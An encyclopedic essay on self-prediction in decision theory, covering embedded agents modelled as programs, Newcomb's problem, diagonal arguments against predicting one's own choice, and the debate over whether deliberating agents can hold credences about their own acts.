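# Self-Prediction and the Black-Box Treatment of an Agent's Own Decision Procedure

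## Agents, predictors and programs that refer to themselves

A self-prediction is a belief about one's own choice, held before making that choice. A woman who has ordered the fish on each of her last twenty visits to a restaurant may expect to order it again before she opens the menu. Once she decides on the fish, she knows what she will order because she has decided, not because she has predicted it. Self-predictions are a problem for decision theory (the study of which choices are rational, given what the chooser believes and wants) because the person who makes one can also make it false. The problem is worse when the chooser is a computer program, because its code determines its output and it may be able to read that code. One response is the black-box treatment, in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure through the outputs the procedure might return and ignores what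 it knows about how the procedure reaches them.

Philosophers have argued about choice under prediction since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. By then, logicians had spent decades studying what formal systems can prove about themselves. From about 2009, a loose group of researchers combined the two subjects. Several of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to one of the theorems the group relies on. LaVictoire explains that they needed logic to deal with the self-reference that arises when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe", which the theorem illustrates.

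### Choosers and worlds as programs

A decision procedure is the process that turns what an agent knows into its choice, treated here as a program. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes one as source code S that receives a string X, containing all the agent's memories and observations, and returns a string Y, the decision. The program here is deterministic, so it always returns the same Y for the same X. In simple examples the procedure needs no X, so it is written agent() and returns a number that stands for an act.

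The world can also be a program. In Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), world() is a short piece of Python that calls agent() and returns a utility, a number for how good the result is. The agent can read the source code of both, and nothing is random or hidden, but it still has to decide. Such a world program is a toy example. Dai suggests viewing the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, but he considers it an open problem how to translate someone's preferences about the universe into preferences about such a program.

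A textbook decision problem is a function that takes an act and returns a result, so the agent can evaluate every act and pick the best. The brackets in world() are empty because it takes no act as input. It is one computation with one result, and the agent's choice is a step inside it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice of act is one more fact about that environment, and since she will only ever take one act, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an act that is better than the others.

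Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It lacks clean channels for input and output, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These features are related. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for other copies of it, and then it is no longer obvious where the agent's output enters the world.

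### Programs that contain their own text

An agent that reads its own source code seems to face a regress, since a program that held a full copy of its text would have to be longer than itself. Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that prints its own source code: it stores a text with a gap in it, then fills the gap with that same text in quotation marks. As *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* explains, the technique works just as well for putting the complete source into a variable, which these two lines of Python do:

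```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s'
me = s % s
```

After the second line runs, the variable `me` contains an exact copy of both lines. More instructions can follow, as long as the stored text includes them too, so an agent of any complexity can access its own code. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to let an agent and its world refer to each other.

An agent can have its own source code without knowing what that code will return. If it tries to find out by first running a complete copy of itself, the copy will do the same, and so on without end. The agent needs a way to draw conclusions about a program without running it, and much of the work on embedded agents has used proof for this.

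### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. It must be possible to check mechanically whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the system proves a statement if some proof ends with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that provability is always relative to a system, since a sentence that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom.

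Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for whole numbers. It has axioms for counting, addition, multiplication and induction. PA is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers. Programs can be coded the same way, so "agent() returns 1" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. A program can therefore search for proofs about itself by listing every string of symbols up to some length and checking whether each one is a valid proof.

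In these systems, a sentence of the form "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. For example, PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 5, then agent() returns 7" for any agent. This convention is harmless in arithmetic, but less so when P describes an action that the agent won't take.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* give an equivalent definition, that at least one sentence is unprovable. The two agree because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Soundness is a stronger property: a sound system proves only true sentences, which for PA means sentences true of the ordinary whole numbers. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

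The converse fails. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is not consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If the added axiom led to a contradiction, PA could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, even though the added axiom is false. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) shows that the system even proves its own inconsistency, because it contains PA and so inherits any contradiction in PA. An agent that acted on the theorems of such a system would never meet a contradiction, but it might still act on a falsehood about its own behaviour.

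### Newcomb's problem and the twins

Nozick named the puzzle after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

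| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Slepnev writes the problem as a world program in which agent() returns 1 for one box and 2 for both. With the variables renamed and the steps spread out, it looks like this:

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
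    act = agent()
    return opaque + (1000 if act == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() makes the prediction, and the second makes the agent's choice. Neither call influences the other, but both return the same number because they run the same deterministic program, so world() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, not the other two sums in the table. This program idealises the predictor, which never errs and runs the agent's exact code. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor that has been right in 99% of similar cases and might use a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. A program for that version would need a faulty copy of agent() in the first line, or a random error.

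The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin version, the players reason in exactly the same way and know it, but they are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem for each player, and the resemblance is clear in code. If both twins run agent(), with 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, the world program is the one above with the variable prediction renamed twin.

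The twins must also have the same input. If one sees a blue wall and the other a green one, and the procedure uses wall colour, identical source code no longer guarantees identical choices.

In a related set-up, each program can read the other's source code before the game. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes an early program by Moshe Tennenholtz that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither owner could gain by submitting a different program. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic to build agents that can cooperate without having identical code. The twins in the original dilemma make the same choice without reading any code, because two runs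 of the same computation give the same answer.

### Two rules for rating an act

Paul Weirich's entry *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is pointless whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. She ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Any good decision rule must therefore weight the possible states of the world by probabilities that depend on the act. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on which kind of dependence to use.

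Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect on learning that it was done. Writing A for the act, S for a possible state of the world, P for probability and u for utility, and summing over all the states:

EDT(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

P(S | A) is the conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A). It is undefined when P(A) is zero, so an agent that is certain it will not do A cannot calculate it.

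Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978, the conditional probability gives way to the probability of a conditional:

CDT(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A and S)

Here A > S means "if A were done, S would obtain". The difference appears when one event is evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, but it has no effect on that toss. Lewis and Brian Skyrms wrote causal formulas that build the causal facts into the states instead of using such conditionals. Weirich notes that these formulas give the same verdict in Newcomb's problem.

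In Newcomb's problem, the relevant state is the forecast. Conditional on either act, the predictor very probably foresaw that act, and with a predictor as reliable as the one in the puzzle, the evidential formula ranks one-boxing first. The causal formula uses the same probability that the opaque box is full for both acts, because the act cannot influence a forecast already made. Taking both boxes then always adds $1,000, so the causal formula ranks two-boxing first.

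### Three questions about one choice

Newcomb's problem combines three questions that can have separate answers. One is whether the agent can know its choice before making it. The agent has the source code that determines the output of agent(), but this may not be enough to predict that output, because an agent that consults a forecast of its own choice and then does the opposite makes the forecast wrong. This is the core of what logicians call a diagonal argument.

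How the agent should represent itself while choosing is a separate question. It could use everything in its source code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it knew enough about itself, it could then tell that all but one of its options were inconsistent with the facts, which would make them hard to compare. Alternatively, the agent could treat its own output as unknown and work out only what would follow from each number agent() might return.

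Decision theorists disagree about what else depends on the choice. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes, which leaves out the forecast and the twin. On Dai's account, if another program always returns the same output as S on the same input, the choice of S's output also has consequences for everything that runs that other program, even where S itself never runs. An agent can work out what depends on its choice without knowing what it will choose. It may have no idea whether it will cooperate and still be certain that its twin will do the same.

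## The contradiction in knowing one's own choice beforehand

The diagonal argument, in which an agent defies a forecast of its own choice, starts from four premises about a single act:

1. A prediction of the act exists before the agent acts.
2. The agent has access to the prediction.
3. The agent responds by doing something else.
4. The predictor is always right.

Any three of these can be true together, but all four cannot. Suppose predict() is a program that takes an agent and forecasts what the agent will return. Two lines are enough to defeat it:

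```
def agent():
    return 2 if predict(agent) == 1 else 1
```

agent() returns 2 if predict(agent) returns 1, and returns 1 otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way, and a better algorithm for predict() would not help, because agent() uses only the final answer. Running agent() inside predict() would not work either, because the two programs would call each other forever.

Giving up any one premise removes the contradiction. A predictor that always returns 1 is merely wrong about this agent. An agent that never sees the forecast cannot set out to falsify it. An agent that returns whatever predict() returns makes the forecast true, which is the simplest case of a prediction that remains true once the agent knows it. The agent must also actually defy the forecast, since a forecast can be right about an agent that could have defied it but didn't.

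A predictor that gives probabilities can still be proved wrong by someone who sees its forecast. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that is 99% accurate about a man called Bob as long as he has not seen its predictions. Bob rebels against any forecast he sees. He refrains from an act if the forecast gives it a probability of 50% or more, and does it if the probability is lower. Any estimate the researchers show him will therefore be off by at least 50 percentage points.

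Bob could also be his own prediction machine. Making the forecast would then give him access to it, so as long as he remained a rebel, he would have either a false forecast or none. Askell mentions a possible exception, in which Bob might be unable to avoid predicting his act correctly in the moment between forming the intention and acting on it, when it is too late to rebel.

### The same proof about halting

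The halting problem is to find a general method for determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a program halts() could do this. Someone could then write a second program that runs halts() on its own code, runs forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". Either result would be wrong for this program.

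In the halting problem, the only premise we can reject is that a correct halts() exists. If halts() is a program, another program can call it and do the opposite, which guarantees both access and defiance. Askell points out that people resolve other puzzles with this structure differently. When a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception, people usually conclude that something must stop him, so they reject defiance instead.

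A universal predictor of choices would also solve the halting problem directly. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, argue for this with an agent that returns one number if a given program halts and another if it doesn't. No program could do that in general, but the argument works if the agent instead runs the given program and returns 1 once it halts. The agent then makes a choice if and only if the program halts, so a method that could always predict whether an agent will choose could also determine whether any program halts.

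*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) defines an inference device in very general terms and proves that every such device fails to infer some function. The proof, which has the device try to infer itself, holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, and even for devices more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The result does not rule out a second device that can infer the function the first cannot.

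### MacKay and the unbelievable description

Bob is contrary by temperament, but the brain researcher Donald MacKay thought the difficulty would arise for any chooser. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and writes down what is about to happen there. Reading a description of his own breathing may quicken the man's breath, but the scientist can calculate that effect in advance and adjust the description until it is true. MacKay denies that this can work for the part of the brain that will take in the description. That part is still blank, and believing the description would change it, so a correct description would have to fit a brain that already believed it.

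MacKay concludes that the description is not simply true, because he takes a truth to be something that anyone would be right to believe, and the man would be wrong to believe this. The choice is "logically indeterminate" for the man until he makes it, even if his brain is a deterministic machine and a silent observer predicts the choice correctly. No prediction of a choice is therefore binding on the chooser.

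This claim is stronger than the diagonal argument, and both steps towards it are doubtful. The breathing example shows that a description can allow for its own effects. A description of the man's brain after he has read it need not match his brain now. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, argues that an observer with a powerful enough algorithm might find a prediction that includes the effects of announcing it, though he admits this is only his intuition. No such prediction exists for Bob, but one may well exist for a man who does not want to defy it.

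The other doubtful step is MacKay's idea of truth. "Anna has no idea that there will be a party" can be true, although Anna could not believe it without making it false. Fink is persuaded by J. W. N. Watkins's 1971 reply, which treats the scientist's forecast as holding only if other things are equal. Telling the man the forecast makes other things unequal, but he and the scientist can still agree on what he would do if nobody told him anything. A more modest version of MacKay's claim survives. If a forecast assumes that the man will not hear it, then once he has heard it he has no reason to expect it to come true.

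### Scriven's silent predictor

In the cases so far, someone shows the agent a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven thought this was unnecessary. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he considers a predictor who says nothing and a chooser who works out the prediction himself. The chooser is rational, has at least two alternatives, and gains more from surprising the predictor than he could lose by taking a worse alternative. He also knows exactly what information the predictor has and can calculate what follows from it before he must choose.

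Suppose the predictor's information implied that the chooser would pick a particular alternative. The chooser would draw the same conclusion and pick something else, making the conclusion false. Information that implies a falsehood must itself contain something false. So if everything the predictor knows is true, it implies no prediction of the choice at all. Scriven considers this worse than having to keep a prediction secret, because then the predictor would at least have a prediction.

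Working out a prediction and then reversing it does not help the predictor, because the chooser duplicates the predictor's final answer, however many reversals came before it. With more than two alternatives, reversal would not even produce a definite prediction.

Scriven tries to prove by experiment that he is capable of the necessary defiance. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made. But he heard every guess, so the experiment does not show that he could have worked out a prediction that nobody told him.

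In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson identify a gap in this part of the argument. If the predictor fails only because he runs out of time, that doesn't make the chooser unpredictable in principle. Scriven therefore needs both of them to have enough time to finish their calculations, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, because each calculation depends on the other. The predictor must work out what the chooser will calculate, and the chooser must repeat the predictor's calculation.

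Suppose one program, the predictor, has to predict whether another program, the chooser, will return 0 or 1. The chooser runs a copy of the predictor for up to a million steps. If the copy produces an answer in that time, the chooser returns the opposite. Otherwise it returns 1. Any predictor that finishes within a million steps is therefore wrong, but a slower one can simulate the chooser's full run and correctly predict 1. A chooser with a higher step limit could make that predictor wrong too, but a predictor with even more time could still predict that chooser correctly.

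For every predictor there is thus a chooser it cannot predict. Scriven wanted to show that a single chooser could escape every predictor, but this does not follow. Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser with no deadline, who can delay his choice for as long as the calculation takes. If the predictor has no deadline either, the chooser might have to calculate forever, which they do not accept as possible even in principle.

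Their reply defeats Scriven's argument about silent predictors, but it does not help a predictor that must reveal its answer, as Bob's machine does. In the two-line program, agent() likewise waits for predict() to finish, however long that takes, so taking longer does not help predict() succeed.

### How long a general method must take

Lewis and Richardson used time as an objection, and the physicist Seth Lloyd later proved a theorem about it. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Lloyd treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no to any problem put to it. His examples include a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. Each decider has a deadline that depends on the length of its program and of the problem, and failing to answer in time counts as no. The deadline makes every decision computable, because one can run the decider until time is up and look at the result. Lloyd asks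 whether a general method could find the answer within the deadline.

Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every problem, both going on forever. Its corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, reads yes, no, yes. Reversing each answer gives no, yes, no, and so on down the table. A decider that gave these reversed answers would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and likewise from every other decider. If a general method could work out any entry within the deadline, a decider could use it to find the diagonal entry and return the opposite, still within the deadline. But every decider that meets the deadline already has a row in the table, and this one would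 differ from all of them. Any general method must therefore take longer than the deadline for some decisions. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the underlying theorem in 1965. They also showed that computing the reversed answers takes no more than roughly the square of the time allowed.

Lloyd applies the same reasoning to deciders that can simulate other deciders and themselves. He concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", because any general method of answering questions about their own decisions must sometimes take longer than making those decisions.

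The slogan is stronger than the theorem. A method that can predict every decider must be slow for some of them, but a particular decider may be very quick to predict. In Lloyd's own example, he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, without needing to simulate his deliberation.

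The three versions differ greatly in strength. MacKay's claim covers every choice, while Scriven's covers only the choices of well-informed contrarians. Lloyd's theorem implies nothing about any particular choice, but it is the only version whose premises critics cannot reasonably reject.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, object to Lloyd's use of his theorem to explain why people feel free. They argue that the speed of a prediction has nothing to do with whether anyone actually is free. Their example is a cook, John Smith, who may remember his late Canadian wife one morning and make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose scientists scan his flat the evening before and lock a computer in a safe to simulate what he will do. If the computer finishes before breakfast, they can show him the prediction as he cooks. If it finishes afterwards,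 they can open the safe and show him that the previous night's data already led to the omelette. The implications for John's freedom, whatever they are, should be the same in both cases.

On their view, the relevant question is whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts, including the memory of his wife, to get the right answer. If every successful simulation must contain a copy of those thoughts, then John has some claim to be the source of his decision. Krumm and Müller conjecture that universal computers reproduce the outputs of most programs through some form of step-by-step simulation. They have not proved this, and they spend much of their paper looking for the right way to state it formally.

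### Who can still predict a choice

None of these arguments shows that an agent can't know its choice if it doesn't defy predictions. An agent whose program is just "return 1" can read its code and know what it will do. Scriven accepts that his theorem does not apply to compulsive people or to a rational benevolent man, whose behaviour others can often predict even when he knows of the prediction. An agent is contrary only if it has some reason to be or its designer makes it so. Some researchers do this with the diagonal step, to stop an agent from proving what it will do.

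Many programs that cannot see predictions of themselves are easy to predict. A thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold, so anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can predict what it will do. Lloyd grants that many decisions remain predictable despite uncomputability, although no general procedure can separate these from the rest. If a predictor is allowed to make mistakes, better algorithms can keep reducing its failure rate, but never to zero.

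The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that self-reference cannot stop one person from predicting another's choice. The predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the chooser. For example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The predictor must not reveal her prediction before the chooser acts, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. Aaronson thinks that reliable predictions of this kind would change the chooser's idea of himself as much as hearing them in advance would.

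Askell draws a related thesis from Bob's case, "deliberation limits prediction". She argues that if agents are free to choose, we cannot always predict what they will do, even if we have full information about them and their situation and they do not choose at random. This thesis is weaker than the older claim that people cannot predict their own choices while deliberating, because it allows that they often can, but it is stronger in that it also covers predictions by other people.

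Suppose the researchers show Bob an estimate of 70%. A second machine, whose output they hide from him, could use that 70% as part of its data and correctly predict that Bob will refrain. Full information about Bob and his situation therefore permits a prediction, provided he doesn't learn of it in time to defy it. Scriven noticed that even a determined contrarian with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. If one machine predicts that Bob will act and another predicts that he won't, one of them will be right.

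Askell suspects that her thesis, if true, is not very worrying. The failures arise when a prediction causally affects the thing predicted, and it is not surprising that accurate prediction is sometimes impossible in such cases.

### Predictions as causes

The philosopher Jenann Ismael develops this causal point in detail in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). She imagines a box that flashes red if it is told that it will flash green, and green if it is told that it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build and can be entirely deterministic. She then imagines connecting it to a "natural oracle", a part of the universe that knows enough about the past to predict everything that will happen. If the oracle has to give the box its prediction, either the prediction is wrong or the box breaks down.

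Ismael thinks the puzzle is about causes and can be stated without the word "prediction". The input to the box is a physical event that happens before the flash and helps cause it. More data, time or computing power does not let the oracle forecast the box's behavior correctly, because the oracle's own output is one of the causes of that behavior. Ismael compares this with a rocket described by the philosopher John Earman, which fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on. The switch comes on only if the rocket's sensor detects the probe arriving, so the rocket would fire if and only if it did not fire. The oracle and the box produce a similar loop without time travel, since in a deterministic world complete information about the past is also information about the future.

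Ismael concludes that natural oracles are impossible, even in a deterministic world. In Newtonian physics, any list of past events is compatible with the existence of something else that changes the forces on the event being predicted. The list determines the future only when combined with the fact that nothing else exists, and no part of the world can ever know that.

This explains why nobody inside the world could predict everything, but it may not explain why nobody can correctly tell a simple box what it will do next. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* raises a similar worry about accounts that blame imprecise measurement. If a box turns on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, rough information about the lever is enough to predict the light, so imprecision cannot be why a revealed prediction fails. Dorst also notes that an intelligence outside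 the universe could easily predict the box, because the box could not respond to its prediction. The same is true of an observer inside the universe who keeps her prediction from the box. In both cases the causal account gives the right answer without appealing to what an observer can know about the whole world.

### Free will

The two-line program is deterministic and still defeats its predictor, so determinism does not imply predictability. Scriven drew this conclusion, and he thought that an exact explanation of the contrarian's choice could still be available afterwards. According to the encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction*, some philosophers took the impossibility of knowing a decision before making it as a refutation of determinism, but the program is a counterexample to that inference.

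Lloyd suggests that compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, can use his results to justify the sense that one's decisions are open, while incompatibilists can use them to explain why people have this illusion. Critics reply that unpredictability is the wrong test for free will. Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, find it unsatisfactory to identify free will with unpredictability instead of genuine freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the worry is that physical necessity links our actions to the distant past, whether or not anyone can predict them.

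Fink agrees that being unpredictable to others does not make a person free, but he gives the chooser's own ignorance a larger role. While someone is deliberating, she must regard more than one option as possible. If she already knew the result, she would already have made her decision.

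## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options

Fink's deliberator cannot yet know what she will choose, but she might think one option more likely than another. Lying in bed at seven in the morning, she might think it 70% likely that she will stay there. That figure would be an act credence, the probability, or degree of belief, that an agent assigns to one of its own options while deciding among them. Some philosophers deny that she can have one, or that she should. One of them, Isaac Levi, gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

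### The weak and strong theses

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz separates two versions of the slogan. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice does not assign a probability of zero or one to any of the options. The strong thesis is that the agent assigns them no probabilities at all. Most defenders apply both theses only to the choice at hand, so on Monday the woman may predict what she will do on Tuesday morning, just as she might predict what her neighbour will do.

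If she had good evidence for her 70% on Monday, she still has that evidence when she wakes up on Tuesday, so it is unclear why the figure should disappear. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the strong thesis could divide the mind into modules. One module makes forecasts and keeps the 70%, while another makes the choice without access to it. A programmer could easily build an agent like this.

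Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects that Rabinowicz misstates even the weak thesis. An agent choosing between A and B is certain that she will do one or the other, so she does assign probability one to a prediction about her choice. Levi calls this a quibble, but he also points out that something with zero probability can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of this is zero. In Levi's own version of the thesis, the agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, which means that nothing she is certain of rules it out. An option with zero probability can meet this condition, although the difference between zero probability and impossibility matters mainly when there are infinitely many options.

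The strong thesis also rules out some probabilities for things other than the agent's own options. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote an example from Alan Hájek, a critic of the thesis, who imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq. His wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot assign a probability to going to Iraq, he cannot assign one to her worrying either.

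Levi finds the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent believes that the forecast, whatever it is, has a 99% chance of being right. If she also thinks it 60% likely that the predictor forecast one-boxing, she must have an act credence of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 59.8%, for one-boxing. Levi concludes that if deliberation crowds out prediction, this is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz's discussion suggests a reply, since evidential decision theory needs only the probability of each forecast given each act. An agent who starts with those probabilities, and has no opinion about how likely either forecast is, can apply the theory's formula without an act credence.

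### Betting on one's own act

Wolfgang Spohn published his argument for the strong thesis in 1977. Like Levi, he assumes that credences guide action, so that bets can measure them. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who compared going to the station with betting that a train will run. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if some event happens, and 90 is both the most a person would pay for it and the least she would sell it for. Her betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and her credence in the event is also 0.45.

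Spohn argued that this method fails for the options an agent is choosing among. Suppose option A is worth 10 to an agent and option B is worth 9. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that costs 2 and pays 4 if she does B, a net gain of 2.

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the ticket | 10 | 9 |
| Buy the ticket | 8 | 11 |

Her best plan is to buy the ticket and do B, which is now worth 11. Buying it shows that she is going to do B, but not how likely she thought B was before the offer, because she only needed to be able to do B, not to think it likely.

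The ratio of price to payout, which should reveal her credence, doesn't affect her choice. A ticket that costs 98 and pays 100 also brings a net gain of 2, so it is just as attractive. One that costs 0.50 and pays 1 has the same ratio as the original ticket, but it raises the value of B only to 9.5, so she refuses it and does A. No ratio separates the tickets she would buy from those she would refuse, so she has no betting rate for B. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reach the same result for Ramsey's theory, in which having a credence just means being disposed to choose some gambles over others. A bet on one's own act can't serve as such a gamble, because it only adds a reward to the act.

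Rabinowicz objects that the agent must be sure she will do B once she has the ticket. If she has doubts, she will hesitate to risk 98 for a gain of 2. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she could work out which option she was going to take, contrary to the weak thesis. He therefore repairs the argument so that she only has to think she would probably do B. The offer of a ticket then makes B more probable than it was before, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

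The repaired argument seems to rule out credences about future acts too, which Levi accepts. If someone offers an agent a ticket today that pays if she goes to the gym next month, that also makes her more likely to go. One could suppose that she forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it, so that it cannot influence her. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that this helps only with future acts, since nobody has time to forget a bet made at the moment of choice.

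Rabinowicz accepts this reply and grants that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but he concludes that they can still have credences in those options. He describes an arrangement that could in principle measure such a credence. The agent agrees either to buy or to sell a ticket on B at a set price, without knowing which the other party will demand, so the agreement gives her no motive to do B or to avoid it. Suppose her credence in B is 0.3 and the ticket pays 100 if she does B. At a price of 30, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At 40, buying would cost her 10 on average, so a cautious agent who looks at the worse of the two expected values refuses. She accepts only a price of 30, which matches her credence of 0.3.

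Rabinowicz admits that real people would nearly always have some idea of which side they would be on. The result also depends on the cautious rule. Under Levi's own rule for such choices, she would have to refuse even the matching price. Still, an act credence could affect behaviour in at least one sense under this arrangement.

### Certainty about choosing well

Levi's argument uses a ticket that pays out if the agent does A, the better of options A and B. At any price below the payout, she can buy the ticket, do A and come out ahead. Even at the full payout she loses nothing, so her betting rate for A is 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will do A, and by the weak thesis B is then no longer an option. In every choice, then, she would regard only the best options as available, and a rule for choosing well would exclude nothing. Levi gives up act credences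 to avoid this result.

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, the agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do A, but unwilling to pay full price for the ticket alone. Levi answers that this changes the case. His agent controls both the purchase and the act, so once she chooses the combination, she has no room to doubt that she will do A. If she considers the ticket by itself, she is no longer deliberating about A, and Levi accepts that she can then have a credence that she will do it.

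This answer protects Levi's example but narrows his conclusion. He says he always meant the argument to assume that credences match betting rates, and he does not claim that act credences are incoherent. An agent may have them if she does not use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they are then "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". His position therefore also depends on the claims that an act credence has no other use and that nobody can choose between options while certain which one she will take.

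### An option's own probability

Spohn had a simpler argument for uselessness. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is. In evidential decision theory, the probability of the act cancels out of its expected utility. Suppose a commuter thinks it 20% likely that she will take the train, and 18% likely that she will take it and arrive on time. The probability of arriving on time given that she takes the train is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. If she comes to think it 60% likely that she will take the train, and her opinion of trains stays the same, the 18% rises to 54%, and 0.54/0.60 is again 0.9. With p for the act credence and q for the probability of a state given the act:

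P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = pq / p = q

The expected utility of taking the train depends on q, the agent's credence in an outcome given that it takes the train, and not on p, its credence that it will take the train. Calculating q by dividing by p fails only when p is zero, which is one reason a proof that the agent will not take an option can interfere with the agent's choice. Ramsey thought that people could have a definite q without a definite p, in which case they would not need p to calculate q. In causal decision theory, an act credence can matter indirectly when the act is evidence about the state of the world, and can change which option is best.

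An agent's credence about what she will do is also a poor reason for acting. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers someone who thinks she will probably stay in bed and takes this as a reason to get up. If it persuades her, she should no longer think she will probably stay in bed, so she loses her reason for getting up. The prediction cannot be a reason to stay in bed either, because she thinks it is up to her whether it comes true.

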